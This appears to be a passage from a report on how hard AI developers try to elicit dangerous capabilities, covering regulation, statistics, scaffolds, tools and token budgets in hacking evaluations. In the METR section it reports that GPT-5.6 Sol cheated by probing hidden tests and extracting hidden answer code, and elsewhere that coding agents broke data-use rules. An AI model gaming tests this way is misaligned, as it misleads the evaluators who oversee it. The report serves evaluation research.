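The only publicly known enforcement so far is requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first to August 24, 2026, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives August 29. Mätzler adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't published the names of the recipients. Neither account mentions a fine or a finding that any company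 did too little elicitation.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists at a summit in Dublin that companies do not seem to spend enough time and resources on testing their models, according to an Arabic-language report by the broadcaster Al Jadeed. Her remark has no legal effect. A formal finding would have to identify a company, a model and an obligation.

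In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) doubts that access to the companies will be enough. She argues that the Office is enforcing definitions that providers still partly set, and that it can't see decisions such as when to stop testing because nobody requires companies to disclose them as decisions. This is a fair objection to the part of Appendix 3.2 about misuse actors, where the company's own scenarios determine whom it must match. It is a weaker objection to the requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques, which the Code defines independently of the company's decisions. Still, a company could stop testing at a convenient moment and present that as the natural end of the test, and the Office would have to know enough to ask about it.

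Outsiders can bring such cases to the Office. Mätzler says the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other providers' models. Someone who obtained 55% on a test where the developer reported 20% could file a complaint, and an employee of the developer could use the whistleblower tool to supply information the outsider cannot see.

### California, New York and Illinois

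California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computation to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, so an outside tester who finds a breach can report it but can't sue under the statute.

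SB 53 sets no elicitation standard of its own. A developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses third parties and incorporates recognised standards and best practices. The statute has no equivalent of the Code's Appendix 3.2, which covers scaffolds, fine-tuning and misuse actors. If a developer promises in its framework to fine-tune every model before testing, skipping that step may violate state law. If it promises only "significant effort", the attorney general has to prove that it did not make such an effort, and faces the same difficulties as an outsider, though with better access to the records.

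This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to enforce. SB 53 limits the problem a little by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that deleted a detailed elicitation criterion from its SB 53 framework would therefore have to explain why, if the deletion was material. Anthropic's changelog gave no explanation when such a criterion disappeared from its voluntary policy.

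SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A claim that a model lacks a capability could fall under this rule if it was wrong about a serious danger. But the statute exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested carefully would probably have a good defence if a new scaffold later revealed more capability, but a developer that published a score knowing its software had cut off half the runs would not.

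The EU's elicitation standard could become enforceable in California through a company's own framework. METR's example framework, which draws on both the Code and SB 53, includes a promise of state-of-the-art elicitation. If a developer published one such framework for both jurisdictions, California's attorney general could enforce that promise, even though the state's legislature never adopted the phrase. A company could avoid this by writing separate documents or by making the promise only to the EU's AI Office.

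New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there has been no enforcement yet. Like the California law, the amended act requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the tests. An elicitation case in New York would therefore also depend mainly on what the company had promised.

Illinois's SB 315 is another of these laws on developers' frameworks. When such a law requires a company to publish its framework, critics of the company's testing can compare its promises with its conduct. The state can penalise the company for falling short only if the law also requires it to comply with the framework.

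California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case yet seeking a penalty over how hard a developer tried to elicit a model's capabilities. It is therefore unclear how much effort a court would take a phrase like "significant effort" to require, or whether it would look to the EU's Code for guidance.

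## What a higher outside score does and does not prove

Anyone arguing about whether a developer tried hard enough first has to show that the outside score contradicts something the developer claimed. If the developer in the invented case reported only that the model solved 20 of 100 hacking tasks in the developer's own set-up, an outside result of 55 doesn't contradict that, because both numbers can be accurate measurements of different set-ups. If the developer claimed that the model can't solve even half of the tasks, a sound result of 55 refutes the claim. If the developer claimed that the model would not give real attackers significant help, the higher score removes much of the evidence for that claim but doesn't settle whether it is true, because the tasks are only stand-ins for real attacks.

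### Lower bounds and ceilings

A success establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart add that even this bound may not apply beyond the kind of questions tested. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer a similar share of other questions from the same set, but the problems real attackers face don't come from that set.

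A claim that a model can't do something covers more than the set-ups anyone has tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue for such a claim in cybersecurity. The developer starts with the least demanding ways a model could help an attacker, because a model too weak for these is probably too weak for harder ones. It tests the model on proxy tasks in several set-ups, then tries to show that the model doesn't raise an attacker to the next skill tier, for instance from someone without technical training to a cybersecurity apprentice. Under the template, developers should also list "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim. A higher outside score is a defeater because it gives reason to doubt that failure in the developer's set-ups shows inability.

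Whether a higher outside score undermines the original test depends on how the outsiders got it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a general guide to safety arguments, gives the premises needed to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. One is that fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability to do the test tasks. If the outsiders reached 55 with methods that already existed when the developer tested, they have shown that the developer's elicitation was unreliable. Another premise is that the model will remain incapable as people use and modify it after release. If the outsiders needed a scaffold that appeared after the test, their score undermines only this second premise.

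A developer that publishes only its measurements can still be refuted, because a score of 20 in one set-up doesn't justify releasing a model with ordinary safeguards unless the developer also believes that the model would stay below the threshold in other set-ups. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers then relied mainly on inability arguments to suggest that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm, and Goemans and colleagues note that these arguments were often implicit. Critics can fairly hold a developer to the capability ceiling implied by its release decision, subject to any exceptions in its framework for later advances or unusual resources.

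### What failed attempts leave open

Suppose a model fails a task in all ten test attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten failures are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that succeeds about once in four attempts.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the upper bound on the success rate after *n* attempts without a success as 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*), where *c* is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, it takes 29 straight failures to put the rate below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%. *REIN* (2026), a paper on teaching models to recognise the limits of their abilities, applies the same bound to questions that a model keeps getting wrong. After 16 wrong answers in a row, at 90% confidence, the model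 could still have about a 13% chance of answering correctly on the next attempt.

Low success rates matter because some people can keep trying. If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt, it has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 98% chance in 200. A developer who stopped after 10 attempts would probably have seen no successes, and an outsider who ran 200 would almost certainly have one to publish, although neither made a mistake.

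An attacker who could make 200 attempts unnoticed would still need to recognise the successful one. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much better models do when someone can sample several answers and keep the best, but its calculation assumes a judge that is free and never wrong. This is nearly true in a capture-the-flag exercise, because the flag is either correct or not. A novice with 200 sets of laboratory instructions, one of which would work, has no free and reliable way to tell which one it is.

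The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. If it had had an independent 34.4% chance on each attempt at every task, it would have solved about 88% of them at least once in five attempts. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% on all five attempts.

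Some models gain almost nothing from retrying. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast AI agents operate a computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 everyday computer tasks. Its success rate was 87.2% for a single attempt and 88.0% when a success on any of the five attempts counted. In a faster version of the same set-up, the model solved 40 tasks every time and failed 5 every time. The ten-point gain from repeated attempts in the invented case is plausible, but someone would have to run the attempts to find it, because it can't be calculated from the single-attempt score.

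Failed attempts can still be good evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should shift belief between a given rate of harmful output and half that rate. In a 520-prompt test comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, finding no harmful output favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even a single harmful output would favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five on average. For rarer harms, a clean result is weaker evidence. When the higher rate is below about 0.13%, a clean result is less informative than a single harmful output, which then favours the higher rate. When the higher rate is one in 100,000, a single harmful output is more than 260 times as informative as a clean result, because either model would be expected to produce a clean result.

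Ordinary testing can check thresholds about common events, such as solving half of a set of tasks. Kaur separates this from the question of whether any procedure could make a model produce a given output, on which a reproduced success is strong evidence and a failure to elicit the output is almost none.

Kaur's method can also quantify how much evidence a developer's failed test provides. Suppose that a testing procedure would succeed on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failure then reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the procedure would instead succeed on only 15% of dangerous models, a failure hardly changes the odds. An outside demonstration shows that the developer's procedure failed on a capable model at least once, which should lower both the estimate of its success rate on dangerous models and confidence in the developer's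 other negative results from that procedure.

### Picking the best of many scores

Once a model is public, many groups can test it, and the highest score is likely to attract the most attention. That score can cross a threshold by luck. Suppose a model would solve 45% of the invented developer's tasks on average with the best available set-up, and ten groups each run this set-up once. If the model has a 45% chance of solving each task on every run, each group has about an 18% chance of reaching the threshold of 50 by luck, and the probability that at least one does so is about 87%. Scores on a fixed set of tasks vary somewhat less than this, because a model solves some tasks every time. If only the highest score circulates, the model seems to have crossed a threshold that it doesn't reach on average.

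Choosing the candidate with the best measured score tends to overstate how good it is, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Fowler and colleagues measured it in a related setting. They had 21 models answer each question ten times and picked the model with the best average for that question, which inflated the estimated accuracy by up to 8.7%. In the simplest version of their analysis, the inflation is roughly proportional to √(2 log *L* / *G*), where *L* is the number of candidates and *G* is the number of runs for each. The inflation grows slowly as candidates are added, and quadrupling the runs per candidate halves it.

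The same thing happens when a single group tries fifty prompts on the test tasks and publishes the best result. The remedy is to rerun the winning set-up, preferably on tasks not used to select it, and report the new score.

Luck cannot explain the whole gap in the invented case. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical set-ups varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs on 500 tasks. With only 100 tasks, the spread would be roughly twice as wide, still far short of 35 points. Selection matters most when the developer's score is close to the threshold, or when the outside result beats the developer's by only a few points.

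Picking the highest score can also mean picking a run that broke the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts which American flights will leave late. They tested each finished program on a million flights the agents never saw, and scored it by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715. Ten of 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, for instance by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770.

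Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also tested the finished programs on flights from the following year, and the programs kept only about a third of their improvement, so much of the gain was specific to the year the agents had worked on. An outside group that tunes its scaffold on the same tasks it later reports could similarly find that its gain shrinks on new tasks.

### Contamination, lenient scoring and cheating

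A model can also score high because it was exposed to the test questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that training data often contain test questions and close paraphrases of them. If the exposure happened before the model's release, it raised the developer's score too, so it can't easily explain why an outsider's score is higher. Contamination that affects only the outsider's test, through fine-tuning or web access, is more relevant to a dispute.

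Human help also makes a higher score harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where some credentials were stored. They allow this kind of help because they want to find out what an agent can do once someone removes incidental obstacles, but they want experimenters to document it. If a security expert steers a model past the hardest step of an attack, part of the result is due to the expert. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that a single success shows that a task is feasible, not that the agent can do it reliably. Where possible, they want the best result published alongside the success rate for a given budget.

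Scoring rules can matter more than any of this, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a person would need, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

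METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

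| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three rows cover the same model and the same attempts. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate was far above the range where it considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

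METR based its overall judgment on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post, but it reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

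An outside group that counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success could have reported a time horizon of more than 270 hours and wrongly accused a stricter tester of missing most of the model's ability. The cheating still matters for safety, because a model that breaks into hidden files to get an answer has demonstrated a skill that a hacking threshold might well cover. A developer should therefore investigate such attempts even if it scores them as failures.

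### Why many outside tests come out low

Many published outside tests understate what current models can do. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to sort through papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They could compare the strongest model in the paper with the most capable public model at the time of the test for 12,668 of these. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

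The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It is therefore more certain that the models were behind than how far behind they were. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap is growing by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

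The set-ups are harder to judge because few papers describe them in full. Of the papers with readable full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. For models that can use tools, only 5.6% of papers disclosed whether the model had any. A missing disclosure doesn't prove that the set-up was weak. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many findings would change with a newer model. They estimate that about half of the abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about AI in general.

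These papers mostly aren't about dangerous capabilities, but they suggest that a developer should be cautious about drawing conclusions from outside tests that agree with its own. If an academic laboratory gives last year's model a simple prompt and the model fails, this adds very little support to the developer's claim that this year's model lacks the capability. The absence of any outside demonstration is also weak support, unless the developer can point to people who had good access and tried hard. An outside failure is informative when the outsiders elicited the same model at least as well as the developer did.

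### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Kaur observes that a test result depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers sample attempts, and that changing any of the last four can change the result even if the model stays the same. A comparison meant to measure an elicitation gap should therefore vary only the elicitation procedure.

The developer and the outside testers must use the same version of the model, since a developer may update a model without changing its name, and a helpful-only model may succeed where the public version refuses. They must also use the same tasks, with the same corrections to faulty ones, and the same scoring rules, including what counts as cheating and whether a partial solution earns credit. If one side gave the model internet access or human help, the comparison has to account for this, because either can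 supply the answer as well as draw out the model's skill.

If outside testers allowed repeated attempts, they should also report the single-attempt score and the inference budget, so that readers can see how much of the gain came from the extra attempts.

The outsiders can do all this most convincingly by rerunning the developer's own set-up before they try anything better. If they also get 20 out of 100, they have reproduced the developer's measurement, and the rest of the gap comes from whatever they changed next. If they get 30, there may be a fault in the developer's software, like the bug in the invented case. They can then add the new scaffold and the repeated attempts one at a time. Because these changes interact, the number of points they assign to each will depend somewhat on the order in which they add them.

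Small differences in score also take more than one run to establish. On 100 tasks, with one run on each side, luck alone would produce a difference of ten points or more about one time in ten. The agents that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared were much closer together, and comparisons based on three runs ranked the weaker one ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that telling such agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Confirming a total gap of 35 points would take far fewer runs, but confirming that the bug accounts for exactly ten of those points might take as many as that.

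Finally, both set-ups should be tested on tasks that neither side has worked with, written to the same specification as the originals. If the outsiders' scaffold scores 55 on the original tasks and 35 on the new ones, while the developer's scores about 20 on both, more than half of the apparent gap came from knowledge of the original tasks.

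## Scaffolds, tools and inference budgets

Many outside demonstrations use the same model the developer tested, without fine-tuning, but with a better scaffold, more tools or a larger token budget. Whether the developer should have made the same improvements depends on when they became available and how much work they took.

### What a scaffold does at each step

At each step of a hacking task, the scaffold builds a prompt from the instructions and whatever it has kept from earlier steps, and the model replies with reasoning and a command. The scaffold then extracts the command, runs it on the practice machine, shortens the output if necessary and adds it to the record for the next step. It also limits the number of turns. A fault at any of these points can make a model fail tasks it could otherwise solve.

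Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, rebuilt such a loop at Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' hacking abilities. They used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks, and dropped 15 that were broken or needed missing websites or image recognition. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five actions, cut each output to 500 characters and stopped after ten actions. In this set-up, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 remaining tasks with one attempt each, and 43 with ten attempts.

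The team found the causes of many failures in the logs. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. The team gave the model its full history and longer outputs, installed the software it kept trying to use, and made it reply in a fixed format that the scaffold could read reliably. They also adopted ReAct, a published method in which the model writes a thought before each action. An early version with ReAct solved 83% of the tasks. The final version allowed 30 turns and five attempts, and had a stronger model, o1-preview, write a plan partway through. It solved 81 tasks, or 95%. With GPT-4o planning as well as acting, it solved 79.

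When the team undid one change at a time, the score fell only a little. The agent solved 73 tasks without the fixed format, 77 with ten turns and 78 without the extra software. They didn't test the agent without ReAct, which they considered their biggest improvement, or without repeated attempts.

ReAct had been public since 2022, and the whole project took about five weeks. Most of the other changes were repairs that a competent team would make after reading its own logs, so a developer that had reported the 26 as GPT-4o's limit would have had little excuse. The 95% may be somewhat inflated, because the agent got nine flags right when told to submit them without solving the tasks, although seven of those tasks may have been easy. The paper also contrasts its result with Google DeepMind's earlier 29%, but that difference isn't an elicitation gap because the 29% came from a different model,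 Gemini 1.0.

Palisade later opened elicitation to contestants. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a 48-hour contest in March 2025 with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade chose challenges it expected its existing agent to solve about half the time. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of the four took about 500 hours to develop and another took 17. A third was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, with a prompt about capture-the-flag tasks.

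A week later, some of the same agents entered a contest with 62 challenges, about two-thirds of which required connecting to outside machines. The 500-hour agent solved 20. Palisade's Claude Code entry solved 5, because the team hadn't set it up for such connections. Low-effort elicitation can therefore nearly match the best available on one set of tasks and fall far short on another. The contests compared whole agents rather than different scaffolds around the same model, so some of the differences may come from the models.

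Petrov and Volkov recommend such contests to AI companies as a cheap way to find overlooked capabilities. The $7,500 in prize money understates the cost, since 500 hours of skilled work is worth far more. To run a contest before a release, the company would also have to give contestants access to the unreleased model.

### What tools supply

Tools give a model information that it can't reliably work out by writing text. One example is Project Naptime, the scaffold that sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, based it on how human researchers look for flaws.

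Meta had introduced the tests two months earlier in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024). The model received a complete program and had to give an input that would exploit or crash it, without writing out any reasoning or trying anything first. Naptime let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser for looking up functions, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, and a debugger that could pause the program and show what was in its memory. Another tool automatically checked whether a proposed input worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

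Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's prompt, then compared it with Naptime on the tests for buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. The scores are averages that include partial credit for partial solutions.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
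| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think a model needs a certain level of ability to use a complex set of tools, because it has to chain several tool calls together without a mistake. Adding one sentence to the prompt also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The sentence explained that the task was to exploit a flaw, which both Meta's prompt and the first Naptime prompt had left out.

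Some of the gains in a second group of tests, on crashing programs through memory errors, had little to do with the model. Adding a standard program that detects memory errors raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32, still with Meta's prompt. The team also found that some of the test programs had an easy crash that Meta hadn't intended. Removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime from 0.76 to 0.55.

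Meta could not have used Naptime itself, which Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023 but described in detail only in June 2024. Most of the ideas behind it were public, though. Glazunov and Brand cite work from 2021 and 2022 on letting models reason in writing and from 2023 on interactive testing. Twenty attempts of 16 steps is at most 320 steps per task, which is few by today's standards. A competent team would have let the model reason and run code, even without the expertise to build a debugger interface that a language model could use well.

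Access to a running target can help a model more than extra information about the target. CyberScoop reports that XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed better without a program's source code than an earlier version did with it. XBOW attributed this to the model's ability to reach a flaw in the running system and prove it was there. A developer that tests hacking skill by showing a model source code and asking for flaws could miss this ability.

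### What a larger budget buys

Testers can use extra tokens for one longer attempt, which gives the model time to explore and recover from its mistakes, or for several fresh ones. Until late 2025, long attempts often weren't worth the money. Models lost track of what they had done and kept trying approaches that didn't work, so testers usually ended the attempts early.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing firm Irregular checked whether this was still true on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

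Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens per attempt might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. On the same curve, reaching about 35% would take 100 million tokens per attempt, and reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion. Every tester has to stop at some budget, and a determined outsider can usually use a larger one than the developer did.

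The first part of the curve is cheap, however. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with five attempts per task. At $10 an attempt, that design would cost about $3,550 per model. More expensive models would raise the total, but a large developer could hardly claim that it stopped at 2 million tokens to save money.

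The timing gives developers a better defence. A company that tested a model in mid-2025 could reasonably believe that extra tokens would mostly be wasted, although AISI found that older models also gained from them, but less than newer ones. After March 2026, a company testing a leading model's hacking skills should have known to check whether extra tokens improved the results.

AISI has since measured how much a token limit can distort a result. It estimated a time horizon for its hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate where METR uses 50% for software tasks. For the most capable models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million, according to *More compute, more capability*. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges would take a human expert about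 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

A tester can check for this problem before publishing. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the score is still climbing at the limit:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the score at a given budget, and *g* is the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, *g* is about 10, and the test stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat when *g* is below 1. On the hacking tasks, none of the ten models they examined had a flat curve at 50 million tokens.

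In the logs for the 100 software-repair tasks that McFadyen and colleagues took from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, about 92% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 8% because it ran out of tokens. Raising the token budget on these tasks from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a command line, about a third of the attempts without feedback hit the token limit. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, no model gained anything worthwhile beyond the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, which would make hacking unusually sensitive to the budget.

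McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long. Averaged over six models, the ten short attempts did better on all five benchmarks outside hacking, but the advantage was smaller for newer models. On their small set of mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who gives a new model more tries but not more time per try may therefore miss a good deal of its capability.

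A larger inference budget does not always raise scores. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget brought one unnamed model almost no improvement on the hacking benchmark Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending, while a test of defensive security work showed no meaningful gain. Evaluators therefore need to check the effect of budget for each benchmark and model, and scores that level off may rise again at a higher budget. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about 2 points when its reasoning budget went from low to medium and almost 22 more from medium to high, so a tester who stopped at medium would have wrongly concluded that more reasoning made little difference.

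### How much scaffolds matter for newer models

Scaffolds would matter less as models improve if better models needed less help. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares scaffolds on a benchmark for general assistants, was designed to test whether the strongest models show smaller gaps. A later paper, *Mingbird* (2026), summarises a comparison of three scaffolds and five models on that benchmark, in which the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points.

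Developers have often reported higher scores on software-repair tasks than outside evaluators have. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares companies' published scores with those from a popular open scaffold and finds that the companies' scores are 2 to 4 points higher for recent Claude and Gemini models. It attributes the difference to choices about prompts, how to select among candidate answers, and how to use compute. For Grok 4, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a difference of 14 to 16 points between an open scaffold and xAI's own. The survey also finds that complicated scaffolds did not reliably beat simple ones.

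The best scaffold also varies between settings. ReAct gave Palisade its biggest improvement on hacking tasks. But *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and ReAct performed worst with all three. This is weak evidence about ReAct, because the largest difference between scaffolds was four tasks and chance alone could change a score by two. It is still a reason to try more than one scaffold before reporting a failure.

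A model can also get the same total score with two scaffolds while solving different tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold often changed which tasks a model solved without raising its overall score. Suppose a developer and an outside group test the same model with different scaffolds, and each reports 30 tasks solved out of 100, with only 15 in common. Their scores match, but someone using both scaffolds could solve 45 tasks. That combined figure may matter more than either score when judging whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

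*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes reports that outsiders used scaffolds to get better hacking performance from some models than testing before release had found. XBOW made such a claim about GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) contrasts OpenAI's finding of modest hacking skill with the model's performance inside XBOW's platform. The doubling refers to the improvement in XBOW's own agent after it switched to GPT-5, and does not measure how much OpenAI missed. XBOW sells the platform, so it had an interest in the result. OpenAI could not have obtained such a scaffold ready-made, but it could have asked XBOW to run the test before release.

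### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest recent case of a scaffold changing a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. Its score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tests all models in the same minimal scaffold, which it calls the Standard harness.

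In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this set-up understated its models' abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move. The scaffold also deleted the oldest parts of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

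In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses the features for managing long conversations that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
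| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best result in the Provider Adapter, the developer's preferred set-up, was 37 points higher than the best in the Standard harness and cost about $7,000 less. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level of effort, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 for the whole test, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrected its coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different scaffolds. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%.

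Here the outside tester got the lower score, and the developer knew how to get the higher one. OpenAI uses the settings in its own products and offers them to any programmer who builds on its models. They also saved money, and a competent team trying to get the most out of the model would have switched them on. ARC Prize left them off because it wanted to compare models from different companies under identical conditions. It now reports both scores, clearly labeled.

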